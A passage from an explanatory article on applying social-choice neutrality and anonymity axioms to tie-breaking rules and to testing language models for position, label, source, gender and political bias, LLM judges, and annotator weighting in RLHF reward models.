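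There are also reasons other than symmetry to prefer one result to another. In one of Feys's examples, two voters submit each of the rankings *abcd*, *bacd*, *abdc* and *badc*, for eight voters in total. The groups are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}. Feys counts eight strict rankings that keep the groups together and considers none of them better justified than the others. But all eight voters prefer both *a* and *b* to both *c* and *d*, so the four rankings that put *c* and *d* first contradict a unanimous preference.

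### How rare problem profiles are

Problem profiles require exact coincidences between the numbers of ballots, so they become rare as the electorate grows. Xia calculated how quickly this happens in a model where an adversary chooses a probability distribution over rankings for each voter, every ranking has some chance, and the ballots are then drawn independently. If the adversary can make the average distribution uniform, the worst-case probability of a problem profile with n voters and m alternatives falls in proportion to n^(−m!/4) when m is even, and to n⁻² when m is three. If the adversary cannot create any such symmetry on average, the probability falls exponentially.

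Ordinary ties are much more common. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) derives their rates for many rules, including Plurality, Borda and Copeland. For rules that award points by a candidate's place on each ballot, Xia shows that breaking ties alphabetically or by a fixed voter's ranking can violate one of the axioms at a rate of n^(−1/2). A simple alternative is to consider only rankings with a unique ballot count and break ties using the most common of these. This lowers the rate to n^(−m!/4) or better, which is the best possible rate when m is even.

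To get a sense of the numbers, take 300 voters and three alternatives under impartial culture:

| Event | Approximate probability |
| --- | --- |
| Plurality ends in a tie | 4% |
| Plurality ends in a tie that no deterministic tie-break can resolve without violating an axiom | 0.02% |
| No resolute rule of any kind can satisfy both axioms | 0.001% |

Only about one Plurality tie in 200 is therefore impossible to break fairly. An alphabetical tie-break violates neutrality on all of them.

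Problem profiles are more common in small elections. With three voters and three alternatives, they make up 5.6% of profiles. With two alternatives, they make up 25% of profiles for ten voters and 50% for two voters.

### Making the test fair

A deterministic model that must name one winner fails at least one of the two tests on every problem profile if the tester tries enough relabellings. With ten voters and two equally popular alternatives, no such model can pass both tests on more than 75% of profiles. "Majority, ties to *a*" reaches this limit, so its neutrality score of 75% is not a sign of poor design.

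A tester can find the problem profiles by listing the symmetries of each profile, and set a profile aside if each alternative is moved by at least one of them. With complete rankings, a symmetry must turn the first ballot into one of the ballots in the profile. Each of these determines a single relabelling, so a profile of n ballots has at most n relabellings to check.

This criterion alone still penalizes sensible models. It keeps the profile with two *abc* and two *bac* ballots, where a model can pass only by electing *c*, which every voter ranks last. The tester should therefore also set a profile aside if each alternative that no symmetry moves has a rival that all voters prefer. When the model is meant to copy a known rule, the better criterion is whether at least one of that rule's tied winners stays in place under all symmetries.

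Other ties should remain in the test. When the two ballots are *abc* and *cba*, a model that breaks Borda ties alphabetically elects *a*, although electing *b* would violate neither axiom.

The tester can still use the excluded profiles to report who benefits from each unavoidable violation. In tied elections between *a* and *b*, one model may always choose *a*, another may always follow voter 1, and a third may choose each alternative about half the time. All three fail on the same profiles, but only the first favors *a* in every tie.

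If the model produces probabilities or scores, the tester can keep all the profiles and compare those values before the system picks a winner. On a problem profile, alternatives that a symmetry turns into each other should have equal scores. A network that gives *a* 0.52 and *b* 0.48 on an exact tie has learned a bias. If it gives both 0.5, any bias comes from the software's tie-break and can be removed by using a coin flip instead.

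## Testing language models for neutrality between options

Language models often have to choose between options, such as four answers to an exam question, two summaries or two job applicants. Each option has up to three labels: its position in the prompt, the letter or number in front of it, and the name of the person or organisation behind it. A neutrality test can permute each label separately.

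### Position and letter

Suppose a prompt offers two summaries, *x* and *y*, with the letters A and B. There are four ways to arrange them. The last two columns give the choices of a model that always picks the first option and of one that always picks A:

| First in the prompt | Second in the prompt | Always picks the first | Always picks A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: *x* | B: *y* | *x* | *x* |
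| A: *y* | B: *x* | *y* | *y* |
| B: *x* | A: *y* | *x* | *y* |
| B: *y* | A: *x* | *y* | *x* |

Most tests compare only the first two rows, where the summaries swap places and the letters stay in alphabetical order. Both models fail with the same choices, so the tester can't tell whether the position or the letter is responsible. The last two rows show which one is. The right repair depends on the cause, since removing the letters would help the second model but not the first.

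In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* that bias between answer options came mainly from the letters labeling them. The models of the time, they found, gave some letters a higher probability regardless of the options' content.

### Multiple-choice questions

Much of the early work on option order used models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. Each model took the test four times, with the correct answer always at A in the first run, always at B in the second, and so on. The table gives the gap in percentage points between a model's best and worst accuracy. "Reasoning" means that the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering.

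| Model | English, direct answer | English, direct answer after five examples | English, reasoning | Chinese, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Newer models still show the effect, though it is usually small if they reason first. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but the trend is weak above 8 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 has the largest gap on the Chinese test. That test used 1,425 questions, so a gap of one or two points could be due to chance. The letters moved with the positions, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position.

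A model can strongly prefer one label and still show only a small gap in accuracy when the correct answer moves. Suppose a model knows the answers to 90% of the questions and picks A on the rest. Its accuracy is 100% when the correct answer is always A and 90% when it is always another letter. The gap is only 10 points, even though the model chose by label on every question it couldn't answer. A gap of zero doesn't prove neutrality either, since a model may do better with A on some questions and better with D on others. Testing the axiom itself requires checking, for each question, whether the model picks the same content in every arrangement.

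### Models that judge two answers

Developers use language models as judges to compare chatbots, filter training data and rank documents. The standard test is to show the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different answer each time.

The options in such comparisons are often close in quality, which leaves more room for position to matter. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries of *Guardian* science articles. They first held all summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, because the longer summary had been winning 74% of the decided comparisons. (Afterwards it won 57%.) Each judge had to name a winner. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which it picked the same slot twice,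 with the article placed before or after the summaries:

| Judge | Article before: first slot twice | Article before: second slot twice | Article after: first slot twice | Article after: second slot twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

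Between 24% and 53% of the verdicts flipped. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, so a judge's preference for "first" or "second" is not fixed, and a developer cannot measure it once and subtract it.

A tester who reports only how often the first option wins will miss much of this. If a judge picks the first slot twice in a fraction f of pairs and the second slot twice in a fraction s, the first slot wins a share of

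1/2 + (f − s)/2

of all comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini with the article before the summaries, this is 47%, which looks almost neutral although 28% of the verdicts flipped.

The effect persists in some later models. On SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same slot twice in 795 pairs, choosing the second slot in all but one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in only 106 pairs, choosing the second slot in 68.

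Reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training, also show position bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports it in every reward model tested, including very strong ones. Most did better when the correct answer came first than when it came last. Removing the model's internal representation of position reduced the bias in many cases but did not eliminate it.

Some flips are random. If a judge picks *x* with probability p in either order, independently each time, its verdict flips with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed in a panel of judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Independent noise of this kind can't produce a rate above one half, so position must affect the verdicts.

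Below 50%, one has to measure the randomness by repeating the same prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls the stability of such repeats intra-judge consistency. Suppose a judge picks *x* with probability p when *x* comes first and q when it comes second. After a swap, the verdict flips with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Between two runs of the same prompt, it changes with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the order. The flip rate minus the average of the two repeat rates is exactly

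(p − q)².

If a model picks *x* with probability p = 0.9 when *x* is listed first and q = 0.6 when it is listed second, 42% of verdicts flip after a swap and 33% change on a repeat, averaged over the two orders. The difference is only 9 points, although moving *x* to second place lowers its chance of being picked by 30 points.

### Judges that prefer their own outputs

Position bias is easy to test for because you can reorder the answers without changing them. Authorship bias is harder to test for, because a judge that prefers answers from its own model family may be biased, or those answers may be better.

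*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone can't settle such questions. Suppose the log-odds that a judge prefers answer i, listed first, to answer j are

qᵢ − qⱼ + γ(xᵢ − xⱼ) + β,

where q is quality, β is the advantage of first place, and x is a feature such as length, or 1 for the judge's own family and 0 for others. Adding c·x to every answer's quality and subtracting c from γ leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't distinguish a judge that is biased towards the feature from an unbiased judge of answers that the feature improves. Swapping the order does reveal β, because β then counts for the other answer.

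*Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, uses outside judgements as a proxy for quality. Awuni and colleagues instead compare how different judges treat the same model family's answers, because a simpler statistic mostly measured how good a family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. After the correction, all four families still favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points over 9,312 judgements. In the experiment by Zarei and colleagues, however, GPT-OSS-120b wrote some of the summaries and showed no overall preference for its own compared with the other judges.

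A model's preference for its own output violates neutrality only if it depends on a label. A judge that favors its own style is responding to the text, as a voter might. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tests the effect of the label directly, using eight models and about 41,000 queries. The models associated positive words with their own names and companies. When the experimenters told a model that it was a different one, it favored the assigned identity instead.

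Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to hide authorship by editing the answers. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but removing differences in style more thoroughly brought it back. One explanation is that judges also recognise their own answers by meaning, which editing can't disguise without changing the content.

### Names and sources

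A medical journal's name is some evidence of how carefully reviewers checked a paper, and readers who can't check it themselves have reason to use that evidence. If a model picks more articles from the BBC than from a tabloid, it may be responding to the name, to better reporting, or to both. A strict test therefore has to put different names on the same content.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 12 models, most of them small. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same meaning, attached a different outlet to each, and asked the models which story met higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and shops, and controlled for the order of the options. Many models had strong preferences.

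Some of these preferences reflect expertise. The models chose the label of the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for health papers, but in only 19% for computer vision papers. Others are hard to justify. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to its rivals 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% under its X handle.

In a more realistic experiment, models picked among three real articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source, on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping only the source labels noticeably changed the models' choices, and most models favoured whichever articles were labelled left-leaning or centrist. Without the swap, a study of political bias would have attributed some of this preference to the articles' views.

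The smallest models are the most biased by an option's position, but smaller models had weaker source preferences, perhaps because they know less about the sources. A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will be more neutral in every respect.

### Two candidates for one place

When a model chooses between people, their names and their positions in the prompt can both affect its choice. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in 24 scenarios. Being chosen was good for the person in half of the scenarios, such as promotions and mortgages, and bad in the rest, such as layoffs and evictions.

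Each person had a document, such as an application letter, labelled with a name and an explicit gender. Every pair of documents appeared twice, with the male and female labels swapped the second time. In the favourable scenarios, the models picked the woman in 56.4% of 23,983 decisions. The formula for slots also applies here, so women won both versions of a pair 12.8 percentage points more often than men did. The models' choice of document therefore changed with the labels in at least about one pair in eight.

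Removing the gender field but keeping the names reduced the women's share to 54.1%. In the unfavourable scenarios, the models picked men slightly more often (51.3% of the time). In a second experiment, differences by ethnicity were very small and disappeared when Rozado removed the explicit field.

Order mattered about as much as gender. The person listed first won 57.2% of the favourable decisions in the gender experiment, while the unfavourable scenarios showed little or no order effect. The order estimate is less reliable than the gender estimate because, in the report's example, the documents keep their places while the labels move. If the stronger documents happened to come first more often, the 57.2% figure would overstate the effect of order.

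The documents were also the work of language models, and real applications may differ in ways that matter. The gender result still holds the content fixed, which distinguishes it from a comparison of men's and women's success rates among real applicants. (Changing the name on a single person's file is a related test that belongs with statistical fairness metrics.)

### Models that vote or recommend

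In *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 vote on the same options as the participants in a human voting experiment. The order of the options influenced the models' votes. Giving the models different personas reduced some of the biases.

A neutral voting rule can't correct this, because the bias is already in the ballots, and it can even make the bias worse. Suppose 1,000 model voters are indifferent between two options, and each independently picks the one listed first with probability 57%. The first option then gets about 570 votes, with a standard deviation of about 16, and is almost certain to win. Shuffling the options separately for each voter would make the expected result an even split.

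Recommendation is closer to the tests above, since the model picks an item for someone else. Khan and colleagues had models choose between Amazon sellers and found that instructions could change which facts affected the choice. GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to focus on price.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small models on film recommendations, using conditions from social choice theory other than neutrality. The models violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here requires that the other options on the list not affect the choice between two films, in 30 to 59% of cases. They violated transitivity, which forbids preferring *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, in 5 to 13% of cases. A developer trying to repair a lack of neutrality therefore can't assume that a series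 of pairwise choices will give the same winner as one choice from the full list.

### Paired political requests

AI companies use a looser version of the relabelling test to look for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one supporting each US party's healthcare policy. The two answers should differ in content but be equally helpful. The test has 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories and jokes.

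In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair of answers by choosing between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful". A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic scored refusals and the acknowledgement of opposing views separately.

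These figures don't show which side a model favoured when it was uneven. A model that favours the left in all its uneven pairs gets the same score as one that favours each side in half of them. Reporting the "A is better" and "B is better" verdicts by political side would fix this. The grader also compares two answers, so it needs its own order test. It agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that sounded neutral but avoided the request.

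OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different design, with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader scores each answer separately from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) for faults such as one-sided coverage or presenting political opinions as the model's own. The worst average was only 0.138, for the older model o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

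That last result is hard to interpret because the questions differ in more than their political slant. On immigration, the charged liberal version asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use the military. The first criticizes an existing policy, while the second proposes a new one. They also make different factual claims, so an accurate model has to correct different things.

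Even swapping two party names in an otherwise identical request isn't an exact relabelling, because the parties have different policies and records, and the evidence for one side's claim may be stronger. Any difference in treatment would violate neutrality under an exact relabelling, but here someone first has to judge how much difference the facts justify.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* calls political neutrality impossible in theory, partly because a moderate position is itself a political position. The voting axiom avoids this objection because it only compares a case with its relabelled copy and needs no political centre. A paired-prompt test is still partly open to it, because its designers have to decide which requests are equivalent. They could get closer to the axiom by inventing two policies, putting all the relevant facts in the prompt, and swapping only the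 party names. But this would test only the effect of the names, which leaves out most of what people mean by political bias.

### Repairs and their costs

The simplest way to correct position bias is to run each comparison in both orders. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie, or sending the case to a human, if the verdict flips. This procedure is neutral between positions because it uses the same two prompts whichever order comes first. It doubles the number of runs, and with the judges in Zarei and colleagues' study it would leave 24 to 53% of the comparisons undecided.

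Agreement across both orders is also only weak evidence of a real preference, because a judge that flips a coin names the same winner twice in about half of all pairs. Repeating each order several times helps to separate a preference from luck.

With more than two options, the developer can average over all orderings, as described earlier for voting networks, or compare the options in pairs. Ten options make 45 pairs, which takes 90 runs if each pair is run in both orders. Shuffling the options once per decision takes fewer runs. This gives every applicant the same chance of a good place in the order, but a particular applicant may still lose because of the shuffle. Rozado recommends averaging several runs in random orders for this reason.

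Scoring each option in a separate prompt removes the effect of position and needs only one run per option, but close options may get the same score. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured women when comparing two résumés but came closer to parity when assessing each one separately.

A developer can also let the judge declare a tie. When Zarei and colleagues added only this option and asked about overall quality, verdicts became less consistent in six of eight settings. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet its rate of disagreement between the two orders rose from 53% to 70% with the article first.

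The tie option worked better when judges assessed one criterion at a time, such as fluency, and wrote an analysis before comparing the summaries. Together, the analysis and the tie option cut disagreement by 44 to 65%, compared with using neither. But most of the agreement consisted of ties, and the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9 to 29% of comparisons. Asking which summary was better overall, with no ties allowed, gave a consistent winner in 47 to 76%. The judges answered different questions under the two protocols, and the experiment included no human judgements to check whether the extra winners were correct.

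Reasoning before answering usually reduces position effects in multiple-choice tests, but it takes more time and computation. Li and colleagues found less bias in DeepSeek-V3.2 when they turned on its extended reasoning. DeepSeek-V4 already had little bias, and its accuracy fell slightly with extended reasoning on.

When Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any source, the models' preferences for certain names barely changed and sometimes grew stronger. Hiding the names works better, because a model can't respond to a label it doesn't receive. But it also removes any useful information in the name, and the content may still reveal who wrote it. If the names have to stay, the developer can swap them and accept a choice only if the model picks the same content after the swap. Testing every combination of names and positions for two applicants takes four runs.

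## Testing whether a system gives each person's view equal weight

To test whether a system gives each person's view equal weight, one can use Bachmann and colleagues' model f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ), where X is the request and Pᵢ is what person i has said they want. Pᵢ can be a ranking, a sentence in plain language, or a handful of labelled comparisons, as long as there is some way to tell which of two outputs it favours. The company that builds the system isn't one of the n people, because it decides what f is.

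### Swapping the stakeholders

In the study-advice example, a pupil who likes video games asks the chatbot what to study. The education authorities want the answer to cover public and private institutions, the parents' associations want it to mention scholarships and admission requirements, and eight universities each want their own agenda featured prominently. To test for anonymity, a tester keeps the question fixed, assigns the same ten statements to different stakeholders, and compares the answers.

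The answers are free text and vary between runs, so the tester needs something to count, such as how often the chatbot mentions scholarships. Suppose the request for scholarship information moves from the parents' associations to a university. If the chatbot then mentions scholarships less often, it was giving the parents more weight than the university. Each stakeholder in a prompt has both a name and a place in the list, and the tester should permute these separately.

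The universities are both voters and alternatives. Moving the statement "feature University C" from University C to University D tests whether the chatbot's answer depends on who makes the request, and a sensible chatbot might well trust praise more when it comes from a rival. To test whether the chatbot favours C over D, the tester has to swap the two names everywhere, including in the facts about their courses, and check that they are swapped in the answer too.

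A system that ignores everyone would also pass, so the tester should delete statements and see whether the output changes. Bachmann and colleagues suggest comparing the output with f(X), the answer without any stakeholder input. If every stakeholder prefers f(X), consulting them has made things worse. Deletion doesn't measure weight, however. When ten people split six to four under majority rule, removing any one of them doesn't change the result, although all ten count equally.

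### Comparisons are not people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, X is a prompt and Pᵢ is annotator i's preference among possible answers. Developers usually show an annotator two answers and record which one is better. They then fit a reward model r so that the predicted probability of answer y beating answer z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. It receives the prompt, the winner and the loser, but usually not the name of the annotator.

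Suppose three annotators compare two kinds of answer, A and B. Annotator 1 makes eight of the ten comparisons and always prefers A. Annotators 2 and 3 make one each and prefer B. A wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, although two of the three people prefer B.

The next stage of training can widen this gap. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the ideal result of that stage is a chatbot whose probability of giving an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, it now gives A 80% of the time with β = 1 and 94% with β = 2. If the scores had counted each person once, it would give A 33% and 20% of the time.

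Whether this method is anonymous depends on what counts as a ballot. If a ballot is everything an annotator submitted, the method passes, because exchanging the owners of two ballots changes nothing. But annotator 1's ballot then contains eight votes. The tester should instead exchange the annotators' opinions without changing how many comparisons each one judges. If annotator 1 now prefers B and annotator 2 prefers A, A's share falls from 80% to 10%, even though two of the three people prefer B in both cases. Because the result depends on which annotator holds which opinion, the method is not anonymous over people, although it is anonymous over comparisons.

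Unequal workloads only matter if they go together with a particular opinion. Let Nᵢ be the number of comparisons by annotator i, and aᵢ the share of them in which A wins. The pooled share of A minus the average of the aᵢ is exactly

Cov(N, a) / mean(N).

This difference is 47 percentage points in the example, but it can be close to zero in real data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computes a statistic about annotators' responses twice, once weighting every pair equally and once weighting every annotator equally. The results differ by less than one point in each category.

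### How a reward model handles disagreement

Even if all annotators do the same amount of work, the result depends on how the reward model handles disagreement. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that when there is hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, here an answer's average chance of winning against the other answers.

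The proof is short. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero. This means that the average of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)

over the rivals z is zero, so the model's predicted average win rate for y equals the real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, and therefore ranking by score is the same as ranking by real win rate. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

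For example, suppose that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, B′, where B′ is a slightly worse version of B, and the other 40% rank them B, B′, A. Their win rates are:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against B′ | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer A to it. Without B′, A would win. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this as a natural problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. The scoring method also gives annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If A's supporters pretended to prefer B′ to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

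Everyone has equal weight in this example, so the result doesn't violate anonymity. The same is true of a case that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe, in which a chatbot gives advice on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose that mentioning it makes 80% of users one point worse off and the other 20% ten points better off. Users are then 1.2 points better off on average, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons. Because a comparison doesn't record how much someone cares, counting people equally doesn't mean counting their interests equally.

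Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, propose keeping only the majority's choice when several annotators label the same pair. The reward model then follows Copeland's rule, so A, which beats both rivals, comes first. They add that usually only one annotator labels each pair. For such data, they prove that an answer that wins all its labelled comparisons gets the highest score.

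This guarantee applies to the labels, which may not match what most people want. If a different, randomly chosen annotator labels each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, while B wins both of its comparisons with probability 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. Everyone has the same chance of labelling a given pair, but after assignment one person decides each pair's label. Much of the effect of this random assignment should cancel out over thousands of prompts, since one reward model has to fit them all.

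### Correcting the weights

The simplest fix is to divide each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its annotator made. Annotator 1's eight comparisons then count for an eighth each, so A gets one vote and B gets two. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) calls this "one person, one voice" and combines it with sortition, the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies.

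They used PRISM, a public dataset that records the annotators' demographics. It yielded 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 annotators. Their lottery draws panels of 145 annotators who roughly match US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. In "Hard Panel" training, only the members of one panel count, and they count equally. "Soft Panel" training keeps everyone and weights annotator i by πᵢ, the probability that the lottery selects them:

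L = (1/Σπᵢ) Σᵢ πᵢ Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the average loss on annotator i's comparisons. This equals the Hard Panel loss averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw.

Soft Panel deliberately gives annotators unequal weights, because giving members of the public equal weight can require it. If half of a chatbot's users have low incomes but only a fifth of its annotators do, each low-income annotator has to count four times as much as each of the others. Anonymity then holds only among annotators with the same characteristics, whom the lottery selects with equal probability.

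Sana and colleagues trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters and asked them 3,000 questions about 75 principles, which had come from a broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2 ranked the answers by how well they fitted the principles. For the largest model:

| Comparison | Share of rankings won by the first |
| --- | --- |
| Soft Panel against all annotators, unweighted | 52.0% |
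| Hard Panel against all annotators, unweighted | 61.8% |
| Hard Panel against PRISM's own US-representative subset | 57.6% |

The first row is the cleanest test of weighting because both models had the same comparisons to learn from. The gain is small, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from equal workloads and how much from demographic weights.

The much larger gain from Hard Panel is harder to explain, because its loss is the same as Soft Panel's on average. One difference is that the Hard Panel model went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset, because every model received the same number of training steps. When the researchers retrained it with fewer steps, it still came first, by a slightly smaller margin. They drew only one panel, though, and just 56 of its 145 members came from the US part of the study.

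Other repairs collect or keep more information. With one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to tell them apart, under certain assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each answer a distribution of scores rather than a single score, so the developer can use a wide spread as a sign of disagreement.

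None of this helps if the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. The survey describes a proof that a linear reward model can score answer A above answer B even when every annotator prefers B.

### Merging many opinions into one text

Language models also summarise public consultations, debates and reviews. A tester can shuffle the contributions or swap the speakers' names. The summary should still contain the same views, and if it attributes views to people, those attributions should reflect the swapped names.

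Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers scored how close this came to the original speech. In addition to summarising a debate in one step, they tried a two-level method that summarises each speech separately, merges these summaries by theme, and then writes the final version. The table shows the scores that their fitted equations imply for a speaker at the very start, in the middle and at the end of a debate:

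| Model | One step: start | Middle | End | Two levels: start | Middle | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

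The two-level method makes speakers more equal, but for the Claude models this is partly because the first speakers do worse. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias.

The speeches kept their real order, so this wasn't a swap test, and early speeches may be easier to summarise. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on the same debates the Claude models did best with the start, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 did best with the end. A stricter test would shuffle the speeches, although some reply to earlier ones.

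Other studies of order have conflicting results. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets in different dialects could favour whichever group came first. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports minimal position effects when models combine news articles from different political sides.

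*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) finds no consistent order effect when GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model summarise up to 1,000 opinions. But its measure is not very sensitive. It scores how well the summary represents each opinion, so a common opinion scores well wherever it appears in the input, as long as the summary includes the same opinion from someone else.

The same study reports that all 18 models it tested represented minority opinions less well. On US tariff policy, the gap in representation between people who thought their view was unusual and everyone else was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A related check found a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen groups. This is a concern for a public consultation, but it doesn't show that the models gave some people less weight. A short summary that treats everyone equally will still cover common views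 better than rare ones, just as majority rule counts every vote equally but still leaves the minority outvoted. Anonymity would fail if exchanging two people's opinions changed the summary.

The effect of a speaker's identity is harder to isolate, because parties and language groups make different speeches. Cunningham and colleagues found that the summaries represented left-of-centre parties better, mostly because they left out less of what those parties said. The summaries also represented speeches in languages other than English less faithfully, even when the models worked from official English translations. Errors in those translations, or in the comparison with the original text, may explain some of that gap.

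*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) has a better design for this purpose, though its speakers are AI agents that analyse political statements together. It compares runs in which the agents can see who made each argument with runs in which they can't. The effect of hiding identities on how readily the agents gave way to one another differed between set-ups, and the GPT agents seemed to respond mainly to the arguments themselves. For human speakers, one could swap the names and parties on two speeches, which would show who benefits from the names as well as whether they matter, whereas hiding them shows only the latter.

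A developer can reduce order effects by shuffling the contributions several times and combining the resulting summaries, or by counting the views before writing the summary. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) found that prompts that frame the task in terms of frequencies made opinion summaries fairer, especially with larger models.

### Dividing benefits between people

Some models decide who gets what without using anyone's opinion as input. If the input states how much each person would gain, these gains take the place of ballots. Because the output specifies each person's share, swapping two people's gains and all other relevant facts should swap their shares too.

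In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models in a simulation where the model distributes tasks to recipients who produce different returns. Most models prioritized total output over equality. Common persuasion techniques easily changed their allocations. Models with high scores for general ability were not necessarily good at allocating.

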